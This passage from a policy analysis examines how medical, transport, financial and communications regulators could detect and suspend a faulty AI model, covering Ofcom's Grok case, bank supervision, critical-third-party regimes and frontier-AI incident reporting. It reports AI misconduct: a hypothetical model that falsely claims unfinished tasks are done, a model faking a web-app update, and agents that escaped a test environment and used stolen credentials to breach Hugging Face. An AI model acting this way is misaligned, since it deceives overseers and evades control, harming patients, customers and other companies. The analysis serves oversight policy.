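Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images. It could consider only whether xAI had broken the age-check rules in Part 5, which apply to providers of pornography. Those rules can apply to chatbots, and Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* describes a parallel case against Novi, which runs a companion chatbot. But an age check does not stop an adult user from altering a woman's picture. The UK's data-protection regulator, whose powers do not depend on the type of service, opened its own investigation into both X and xAI.

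X responded quickly to the pressure, telling Ofcom by 15 January that the Grok account could no longer create intimate images of people. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X blocked such images in places where they are illegal and limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. X changed the product, but xAI did not have to withdraw the model.

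The formal case has moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows the case still open, with no provisional decision. Ofcom had found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without an age check, though this was not directly related to the Grok reports. After X fixed the problem, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and made no finding on whether X had met its duties to children.

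### How Parliament changed the law

The government promised to close the gap and amended a bill already before Parliament so that it could. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April, and it lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations that both Houses must approve. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that the 2026 Act defines "AI services" broadly, as internet services capable of producing AI-generated content, but only lays the groundwork for regulating them.

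According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers can use this power only to reduce the risk of harm to UK users from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious crimes, called priority offences. They can exempt some services or set thresholds. They can also cover foreign services available in the UK, provided there are reasonable grounds to believe that the illegal content poses a material risk of significant harm there.

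On 8 December 2026 the UK government began a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers were asking only how to close the gap. The government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) lists the services under consideration, including image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, and the gap that protected standalone Grok remains until those regulations take effect.

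The proposal covers "user-facing" services, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026), so the phone company's chatbot could qualify. But if the regulations follow the existing Act, the duties would fall on the phone company, because it controls access to the chatbot. The bank's fraud screen would probably not be covered, since the Act already exempts services that businesses use internally. Even with a covered chatbot, Ofcom could act on a suspicion that the model has hidden goals only if there were a connection to illegal content or priority offences.

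### Court orders and network blocks

Ofcom can require a company that has broken its duties to take specific steps, and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It cannot shut a service down itself, but in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance it can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or order internet providers to block it in the UK. It can also make interim orders, but it must find any order appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom said in its February statement that the bar for blocking is high and that it would not seek such orders routinely.

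An order against a chatbot would probably not stop other companies' products from using the same model. The order applies to a regulated service, and the Act does not regulate a bank's fraud screen, which is a separate product. Internet providers would block the addresses of the chatbot's website and app, but the bank's supplier may reach the model at another address, from servers abroad or through a cloud company. Microsoft, for instance, has sold access to Grok models through its Azure cloud since 2025.

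The Act contains one possible route to a model's supplier. A court can order an "ancillary service" to stop supporting a regulated service, and the definition covers any service that directly or indirectly facilitates the regulated one. Payment and advertising companies are the obvious targets, but a court might decide that a company supplying the model behind a regulated chatbot also qualifies. This reading is untested. If a court made such an order, the supplier would have to stop supplying that chatbot but could continue serving its other customers.

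Other countries blocked Grok much faster. Euronews (2026) reported that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it the weekend before Ofcom opened its case, and the Philippines followed within days. Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that forbids online services to carry or facilitate prohibited content and lets the ministry have them blocked. Malaysia's communications regulator acted under the country's general communications law, after sending notices to X and xAI and deciding that their replies relied too heavily on user reports of abuse. Neither government had to show that a standalone chatbot was a search engine or a social network.

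The blocks were short. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access in late January after X promised new safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that it could block Grok again if the abuse resumed. While the blocks lasted, people could get around them with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The blocks put pressure on xAI to change its product, but they restricted the public's access to Grok and did not require xAI to stop running the model for customers elsewhere.

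### Service type compared with intended use

For chatbots that developers offer to the public, a law that applies by type of service leaves a smaller gap than one that applies by intended use. A disclaimer that a chatbot is not for medical advice may help keep it outside medical device law, but a disclaimer would not change the fact that X is a social network. Many leading chatbots now search the web, so the Online Safety Act already covers part of what they do. The remaining gap is rather arbitrary, because a developer can move a chatbot in or out of the Act by adding or removing a feature. It is also fairly easy to close, since Parliament can add another type of service to the list, as ministers now propose.

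Communications regulators have less authority than the FDA over models built into other companies' products. The FDA can act against a sepsis tool wherever its model runs, but communications law gives regulators no comparable power over a fraud screen or a hospital's internal software. Adding user-facing chatbots to the Online Safety Act would not extend it to these systems.

Parliament has come closest to regulating models themselves in one part of the Crime and Policing Act, which makes it a crime to make, possess or supply generators of child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. Osborne Clarke note that it is partly aimed at models optimised to produce abuse images. But the offences depend on what someone made or adapted the generator for, so they would usually not cover a general-purpose model that can produce such images but wasn't built to. Other rules based on intended use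 leave the same gap for models with no particular purpose.

Ofcom's influence is greatest when one company controls both the service and the model, as Musk's company does with X and Grok. A fine based on worldwide revenue then gives the developer a reason to act. The phone company in the example rents its model from another developer, so it could respond to the same pressure by changing suppliers.

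## What financial regulators can stop, and how far they reach suppliers

A bank supervisor's authority comes from the bank's licence, so it doesn't depend on what a tool's maker intended or what type of service the tool provides. That authority therefore covers the bank's fraud screen, which fell outside medical, vehicle and communications law. Financial regulators can also sometimes examine or direct outside companies because banks depend on them. If any sector regulator could extend its authority to the model, it would probably be a financial regulator.

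### Orders to a bank

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the state-chartered ones between them. Each can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice after a hearing, and can issue a temporary order if serious damage is likely in the meantime. The law does not limit these orders to certain technologies, so an agency could forbid a bank to use a particular AI model.

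Regulators seldom need to go that far. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that financial regulators mostly oversee AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank is expected to fix. GAO counted 17 AI-related matters that the OCC had issued since the 2020 fiscal year. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. The bank in the four-sector example could face the same kind of action over its fraud screen, whoever made the model.

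Examiners have less room to act than they did a year ago. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the change as reining in warnings and enforcement actions. In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap such limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The standards would make it harder for examiners to act on a suspicion that a model has hidden goals. If a bank uses the model to screen for fraud, the model still catches fraud and the bank has lost no money, an examiner would struggle to point to a material financial risk.

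### Model-risk guidance without generative AI

Bank regulators used the word "models" long before ChatGPT to mean quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as a formula that predicts which borrowers will default. From 2011, the main American guidance on these models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

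The new guidance keeps much of the old approach. A bank should test a model before using it, have independent experts challenge it, and monitor whether it still works. For a model bought from a vendor, the bank should try to understand its design, development data and performance, even though the vendor may keep the code and data secret. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

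A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaced an older statistical fraud score with a language model, the guidance would no longer cover its fraud screening, even though the new system would be harder to understand. The guidance leaves the controls for any excluded tool to the bank's general risk management.

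SR 26-2 is not binding even where it applies, and a bank won't face criticism just for departing from it. But the Federal Reserve notes that regulators may act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly.

Opinions differ on how much the exclusion matters. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general risk-management expectations for banks still apply to generative AI, and that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of it. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have usable tools. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, published in American Banker, argues that regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit large language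 models, but created a risk by not replacing it.

The critics have the stronger argument about stopping a model. The exclusion removed an agreed standard for judging whether a bank had tested and monitored its language model properly, though it left the agencies' powers to issue orders intact. An examiner who wants the bank to stop using the model must now show without that standard that the testing or monitoring was inadequate.

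### The "super intelligence" framework

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that introduced a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order from that autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything previously called artificial intelligence, including simple fraud filters. The term usually means AI far more capable than any human. The framework matters mainly for generative and agentic systems, because Bulletin 2026-13 already covers other AI.

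The framework has 16 components, including human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and vendor risk. It advises examiners to focus more on what could go wrong in a particular use than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. This approach is sensible for ordinary failures, but it gives examiners little reason to investigate the model itself. If one bank used a model for payments and another used the same model for drafting, examiners would look much less closely at the second bank, even though any unintended goal in the model would be present at both.

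The framework treats third-party risk as part of assurance, alongside testing and internal audit. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may need to adapt its checks when it relies on an outside model that the vendor keeps updating. It may also want to reconsider privacy when the provider changes, and to include concentrations in its internal reports.

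The part on resilience is more useful for suspending a model. For its more consequential or autonomous uses of AI, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and keep operating, including what would do the work once the model had stopped. A bank cannot stop screening payments for fraud, so a supervisor could more easily order it to drop the model it uses for screening if staff or an older system were ready to take over.

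None of this is compulsory. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks, and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. The framework also tells examiners not to treat super intelligence as a separate category of risk. A bank could therefore have no plan for suspending its model without violating the framework.

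### American powers over vendors

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962, codified in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, lets a bank's regulator regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for the bank, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The bank must tell the regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. The services covered include sorting cheques, calculating interest and any other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Screening payments for fraud probably qualifies.

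Regulators have used their authority over vendors mainly to check that services are reliable. In 2013 they reached a formal agreement with Jack Henry, a bank technology company, after Hurricane Sandy exposed weaknesses in its disaster recovery. Federal Reserve examiners reportedly visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia in 2019.

It is less clear whether the Act reaches a model developer, because the bank's contract is with the integrator. The Act covers services that a bank has someone perform "by contract or otherwise", which may be broad enough to include a subcontractor. But it may not give a regulator the authority to demand to see how a developer trained its model.

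Under the Act, regulators have the same full enforcement powers over a bank service company, which banks own, as over a bank. For an independent contractor, the Act covers only its performance of services for the bank. Regulators may issue orders necessary to carry out the Act, so they could perhaps require a developer to change or stop what it does for banks. They could not use the Act to regulate what the same developer does for hospitals.

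The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) has no authority to examine credit unions' vendors. Credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, typically cannot afford to build their own AI. NCUA officials told GAO that credit unions use outside AI models for loan decisions, customer support and other core work. Congress gave the NCUA temporary power to examine vendors during preparations for the year 2000, but it expired at the end of 2001. GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider granting the power again, and repeated the recommendation in 2025. GAO reported that, as of February 2025, Congress had not done so. If a bank and a credit union bought the same fraud screen from the same integrator, a regulator could examine the integrator's work for the bank but not for the credit union.

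Regulators are meanwhile relaxing some of their guidance on how banks manage suppliers. They proposed new guidance on 11 September 2026, and Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are open until 16 December. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the proposal would drop the category of "critical activities" and give more weight to a bank's reasonable judgement about risk. Banks could also decide not to keep extensive lists of low-risk suppliers, which might make it harder to find every bank that uses a suspect model, particularly where the model is in ordinary office software. The proposal would also cover credit unions, although their regulator still could not examine the suppliers.

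For the largest suppliers, regulators are moving in the other direction. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) describes a September plan for closer supervision of the companies whose software runs banks' basic operations. Regulators complained that these companies sometimes give banks little information. In November 2025, the OCC had counted AI among the essential services that support core banking functions and warned that consolidation among suppliers could weaken competition. The American Bankers Association has also asked regulators to examine a wider range of suppliers (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Small banks have reason to want federal examiners to question large AI developers, because they have little power to get answers on their own.

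Some state officials want Congress to regulate AI developers directly. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general warned Congress that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which escaped a testing environment in July and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The group asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents and a guarantee that Congress would not override state laws. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the group's position with that of the bank agencies, which excluded agentic AI from their guidance during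 the year. The attorneys general's published demands do not explicitly include a power to halt a model.

### How the UK chooses critical suppliers

Parliament gave British regulators more explicit powers over suppliers because so many financial firms depend on the same few companies. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model providers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. For cloud services, the top three made up 73%. These shares reflect how often firms named a provider, not how much they used its models, and they predate much of the growth in AI agents. They still suggest that competing banks could easily be using the same model to screen for fraud.

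The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 introduced the regime for "critical third parties", suppliers that financial regulators may oversee directly. The Treasury, not the regulators, decides which companies qualify. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the legal test. The Treasury must believe that a failure or disruption in the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. In judging this, it must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and types of firms that use them.

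Designation is deliberately slow. The regulators usually recommend a company, and the Treasury then invites it to respond, normally within three months. The Treasury expects to decide about three months after that, but it can move faster. It designates a whole legal entity and tells it which of its services are material to finance.

The Treasury designated the first four critical third parties in July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names them as the relevant UK and European companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) share responsibility for it.

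In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The July list includes cloud providers but no company whose main business is training AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

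The omission is partly offset because the designated companies sell access to many of the leading models. Through their clouds, Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, Amazon sells Claude, and Google sells its own Gemini. Because Amazon's cloud, AWS, runs other developers' models in its own accounts, a British order to AWS could cut off banks' access to a model there without the developer's help. Banks that bought the same model directly from its developer would be unaffected.

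### What the UK regulators can order

A designated company must manage the risks to its critical services, including risks from its own suppliers, and must tell regulators and customers about major incidents. It must also follow rules on governance, cybersecurity and changes to its systems. If AWS offered a model to banks as part of a material service, regulators might ask AWS how it checks new versions of the model under the rules on suppliers and changes.

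The legislation lets the regulators direct a critical third party to take or refrain from a particular step where they consider this desirable for their objectives. If the company has broken its obligations, they can also prohibit it from supplying financial firms or impose conditions on its services. According to Morrison Foerster, the prohibition can cover both new and existing arrangements. Regulators can also publicly censure the company, but the regime does not let them fine it.

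The British financial regulators can act against a company that supplies banks with general-purpose computing, whatever the banks use it for. On paper, this is the strongest power over a supplier that any sector regulator in the example has. The FDA and NHTSA need a dangerous product before they can act, and Ofcom needs a regulated service.

All of these powers relate to finance. The FCA says its oversight of critical third parties covers only the resilience of the services they provide to UK financial firms, and that designation is not a licence. The regime is limited in this way because Parliament wanted to protect the financial system from a failure that could hit many firms at once. It did not ask bank regulators to judge whether AWS is a suitable supplier for hospitals, and they have neither the staff nor the objectives to do so.

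The focus on resilience is also poorly suited to the suspected misalignment in the example. Resilience mostly means keeping services available and restoring them quickly after a failure. The regime addresses events like the AWS outage that disrupted many financial firms in October 2025, but a misaligned model might have no outages. Regulators could argue that a model pursuing its own goals makes a bank's services unreliable, but they would need evidence of a risk to those services.

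A prohibition could also cause the harm it was meant to prevent. If regulators barred Microsoft or AWS from supplying banks, the banks would lose email, databases and payment systems along with the AI model. A condition on the suspect model alone would make much more sense. Even then, before imposing the condition, regulators would probably want banks to have a fallback.

### How the EU differs

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has a similar purpose. Morrison Foerster reports that the EU has designated 19 critical technology suppliers, compared with the UK's four. The EU list, published in November 2025, includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg, but no company that mainly develops general-purpose models.

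The European financial authorities oversee these suppliers but cannot order them to stop a service. They can inspect a supplier, demand information, and make recommendations. A supplier that withholds information may have to pay a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. After receiving a recommendation, a supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't.

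If the risk remains, national supervisors can act against the banks instead. They first warn a bank that it has not dealt with the risk. As a last resort, they can require it to suspend its use of the supplier's service, partly or completely, until the supplier has fixed the problem, or to end the contract. Before ordering either, they must consider whether it would endanger the bank's operations, and they must give the bank time to change suppliers.

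A supervisor could require banks to stop using one AI service while they kept the same company's servers, without having to show that the model was unsafe everywhere. This is close to the definition of a sector suspension. However, the procedure takes months and begins with a recommendation to a designated supplier. For a developer that has not been designated, supervisors would have to rely on their ordinary powers over banks.

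DORA also helps supervisors find the banks concerned, because it requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and of the subcontractors that support critical or important functions. UK firms will have to submit a similar register of their material suppliers each year from 18 March 2027. The FDA has no comparable list for medical devices. The financial registers may still miss a model deep in the supply chain, since a bank can only record what its supplier tells it.

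### Whether a financial order could reach the hospital

Suppose the developer in the four-sector example is a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which was on the UK's or the EU's first list of critical suppliers. None of the financial regulators could order it to stop serving hospitals.

| Power | Who must obey | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Order against a US bank | The bank | The bank's use of the model |
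| Bank Service Company Act | The integrator, and possibly the developer | Their work for banks |
| UK critical third party powers | A designated supplier | Its services to UK financial firms |
| DORA suspension | EU financial firms | Their use of a designated supplier's service |

None of these orders would stop the hospital's summariser. If the UK Treasury designated the developer, the regulators could limit what it supplied to banks, but they would still have no authority over the hospital.

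An order limited to finance could still affect the hospital indirectly, most likely through a repair. A developer usually runs one version of a hosted model for many customers, and it may be cheaper to fix or replace that version for everybody than to maintain a separate one for banks. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it did not limit the change to one industry. If banks are important customers, their regulators may therefore get a fault corrected in hospitals as well.

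Poor information could also extend an order's effects beyond finance. The integrator may serve both banks and hospitals through one account with the developer. If the developer had to stop serving banks quickly, it might suspend the whole account until the integrator had separated its customers. The medical summariser would then stop working, even though the order applied only to banks. Good records and a reasonable deadline would prevent this, and both the UK and EU regimes emphasise orderly change.

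Neither effect gives financial regulators power over hospitals. The developer could satisfy the regulators by offering banks a different model and leaving the suspect one available to everyone else. This would appeal to the developer if the fault was hard to repair, as a suspected hidden goal would be, because replacing the model in one industry would cost much less than withdrawing it from all of them.

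## Whether anyone would see that failures in several sectors share a cause

A regulator is unlikely to suspend a model unless it suspects that the model is causing failures. The medical, transport, financial and communications regulators would each at first see a few odd failures in their own field. To suspect the model, someone would have to learn of several of these failures and find out that the same model was behind them.

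### One fault in four products

Suppose the developer updates the model in the four-sector example, and the new version sometimes reports a task as finished after skipping part of it. Models have done similar things in tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites a model that was supposed to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version.

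The fault would look different in each product. The hospital's summariser leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and the patient has a severe reaction. The bank's fraud screen clears some payments without checking them. The haulier's software gives a driver a night run without looking up their hours, and the driver crashes. The phone company's chatbot tells customers it has cancelled their contracts when it hasn't.

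Few of these failures would lead to an official report about the software. In the United States the summariser is probably not a medical device, so the hospital would have no duty to report it to the FDA. If the same fault affected a sepsis warning, which is a device, the hospital would have to tell the manufacturer about a serious injury within ten working days, and would also have to tell the FDA if the patient died. The manufacturer would then usually have 30 days to report to the FDA. The "model number" box on the standard form is for the model of the device, not the AI model it uses.

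Banks must tell their regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape (2026) explains in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. The rule covers computer-security incidents that seriously disrupt a bank, so a fraud screen that keeps running but misses some fraud would probably not qualify. If the bank later discovered the fraud, it would file a suspicious activity report about the payments and the people behind them, not about the software that missed the fraud.

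The haulier must keep a register of its accidents for three years, but it need not report on its dispatch software. NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, so it would apply only if the model were part of a driving system. The phone company would have to notify federal authorities if its chatbot revealed customers' call records, but not if the chatbot gave false answers about cancelled contracts.

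Mandatory incident reports from model developers are newer. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required them as of July 2025. California has since required them under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power.

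| Report | Who files it, and with whom | Deadline | Does it identify the AI model and version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device report | Hospital to manufacturer, and to the FDA after a death; manufacturer to the FDA | 10 working days for the hospital, usually 30 days for the manufacturer | No, only the device |
| Automated-driving crash report | Vehicle manufacturer or operator to NHTSA | 5 days for the most serious crashes | It has a field for the driving system's version, but not for a model inside it |
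| Bank incident notice | Bank to its federal regulator | 36 hours | There is no set form |
| SB 53 report | Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No field for either |
| RAISE Act report | Developer to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No field for either |

The last two rows are surprising because a developer always knows which model it is reporting on, yet neither state's list of required items includes the model's name. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists what the state's reporting form must include: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The text of SB 53 on the legal website Counsel Stack has the same four items. A developer would probably name the model in its description anyway. In both states,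 a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York is also building a register of large developers. It opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The disclosure statement described in New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) covers a developer's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not its models or customers. An official who suspected a model of causing failures could use the register to find whom to call at the developer, but not to find which hospitals or banks use it.

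### Why the reports would not meet

Even if all four deployers reported their failures, the failures would fall into different legal categories. The FDA looks for injuries and malfunctions, bank regulators for disrupted systems, and NHTSA for crashes. None of them has a category for a model that gives false accounts of its own work.

The developer laws seem better suited to this fault, but they set a high threshold. California, New York and Illinois, whose own law starts in 2027, define a "critical safety incident" identically. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the four kinds:

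- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

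The catastrophic category covers only harm that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which seems closest to the fault in the example, concerns deception of the developer, but here the model misleads a hospital, a bank and their customers. The patient's allergic reaction is a bodily injury, but an incomplete summary is hard to describe as a loss of control. The definition of catastrophic risk in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) also excludes harm caused by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A developer could use that exclusion to blame the integrator.

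Confidentiality rules also make a shared cause harder to see. Developers' reports in both states are exempt from public-records requests, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries. In California, officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Banks' suspicious activity reports are confidential by law. Companies can ask NHTSA to leave a driving system's version out of the crash data it publishes. UK financial regulators commit a crime if they disclose a firm's confidential information without consent or a legal exemption.

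Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that American bank regulators will limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive supervisory information, partly by reviewing it at the bank instead. This is a sensible protection against hackers, but an examiner who reads a bank's AI records on site and takes no copy has less to compare with another agency's findings.

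The largest barrier is probably practical. When a deployer buys a product, the integrator may not tell it which model the product runs on or when that model changes. Some deployers do not even know which AI products their staff use. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) describes a bank employee who uploaded customer data to an unauthorised AI app. Adding a field for the model to every form would help, but many deployers would have to leave it blank unless their contracts required suppliers to identify the model.

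A regulator that sees only one sector's reports may also have too few relevant ones to recognize a shared cause. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, so a few about one AI tool could easily look like ordinary errors. If four unrelated industries reported in the same fortnight that AI tools had falsely claimed to have finished work, that would be much stronger evidence of a common cause, but only someone who saw all four sets of reports could recognize it.

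### Bodies that connect regulators

Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), of Italy's central bank, argue in *From principles to practice* that individual authorities lack the expertise and resources to deal with language models alone, and that problems could spread faster than in past market disruptions. They want coordination schemes that authorities could trigger instantly. One of their main examples of coordination between regulators is the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

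The forum brings together Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data-protection regulator and the competition regulator. They use it to share expertise and plan joint work, but it cannot make decisions for its members or issue orders. Each regulator keeps its own powers and is still bound by its own legal limits on disclosure. In the four-sector example, the forum could connect the phone company's regulator with one of the bank's regulators. The MHRA and the transport regulators are not members, so news of the hospital's and haulier's failures would have to reach the forum some other way. Canada's Digital Regulators Forum, another of Borgogno and Perrazzelli's examples, also supports cooperation but does not make decisions. It grew out of competition, communications and privacy regulation, so it would not cover the hospital's or haulier's sector either.

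The United States plans a body with wider coverage. ML Strategies' *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026) explains that the White House's AI Action Plan calls for a centre to share intelligence about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure sectors. The centre could cover hospitals, banks, transport and phone networks, but the plan does not describe a power to suspend models. Its focus on threats is also better suited to attacks by outsiders than to faults introduced by routine updates.

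Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (September 2026) proposes a more modest step, in which states would use an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel for confidential safety reports from frontier developers. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of its financial regulator. The RAISE Act also lets that office pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the shared reports stay exempt from public disclosure.

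The proposal is cheap and could work quickly, but it would let states share information without giving them any new power to decide. Sharing might also be one-sided. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says in its recommendations on SB 53 that California's law only arguably allows its officials to share reports with other states. Most importantly, the platform would carry only developers' reports. It would not collect the hospital's injury report or the bank's incident notice, which go to federal agencies on other forms.

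LawAI recommends broader changes in California that would let the state share reports with federal agencies and other states under equivalent confidentiality rules, and send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same vulnerability. The state could also compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved. These investigative powers would improve on current law, which gives the Office of Emergency Services no authority to require a follow-up report.

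A federal reporting system could eventually replace some state reporting. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three state laws let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent or stricter federal standards. If New York accepted a federal standard for incident reports, developers would still have to send copies to the state. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so California could end up with less information than it gets now.

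The state laws already offer one way to connect the four failures. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where they can do so confidentially. The hospital, the bank, the haulier and the phone company could all report to the same office. However, California's officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. A deployer that blamed its supplier's software would also have little reason to report to an office for frontier models.

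### Whether the developer would notice first

The developer is more likely than any regulator to find the cause of a fault that begins with an update, and it may not need any of these reports to do so. It runs the model for all four products and can see how the model behaves across them, at least where its contracts let it look at customers' data. It knows when it released the update and can test the old and new versions on the same tasks. It can also restore the old version without waiting for an order.

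The developer still can't see everything. Where a cloud company runs the model in its own accounts, as AWS does, the developer may see nothing. It usually doesn't learn what happened after the model answered, such as the patient's reaction or the driver's crash. The fault in the example is particularly hard to detect because the model's output indicates success, so a developer that counted completed tasks might think the update had gone well.

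Events in 2026 give mixed evidence about whether developers notice such problems and disclose them. Arnold and Llerena point out that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then published an account that, in their view, state law might not have required. Matias and Zhang add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that had not come to light. The developers evidently had the means to find these incidents, but they looked for them, or disclosed them, only after a public scandal.

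A developer has stronger reasons to fix a fault quickly than to report it, because fixing it keeps customers, while reporting it may alarm them and invite lawsuits. As Arnold and Llerena note, a developer that volunteers details also attracts more scrutiny than a competitor that stays quiet. The RAISE Act's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones are small for the companies it targets, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The penalties also apply only when a developer had a duty to report, and it probably would not have one for the fault in the example.

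The EU's duty is broader because it covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to serious harm to someone's health. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A severe allergic reaction in a European hospital could therefore qualify, provided the developer heard about it. The law is less clear about cyberattacks because its definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems, not models. LawAI reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but not about an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages. The AI Office may share some of what it learns with American authorities under confidentiality agreements.

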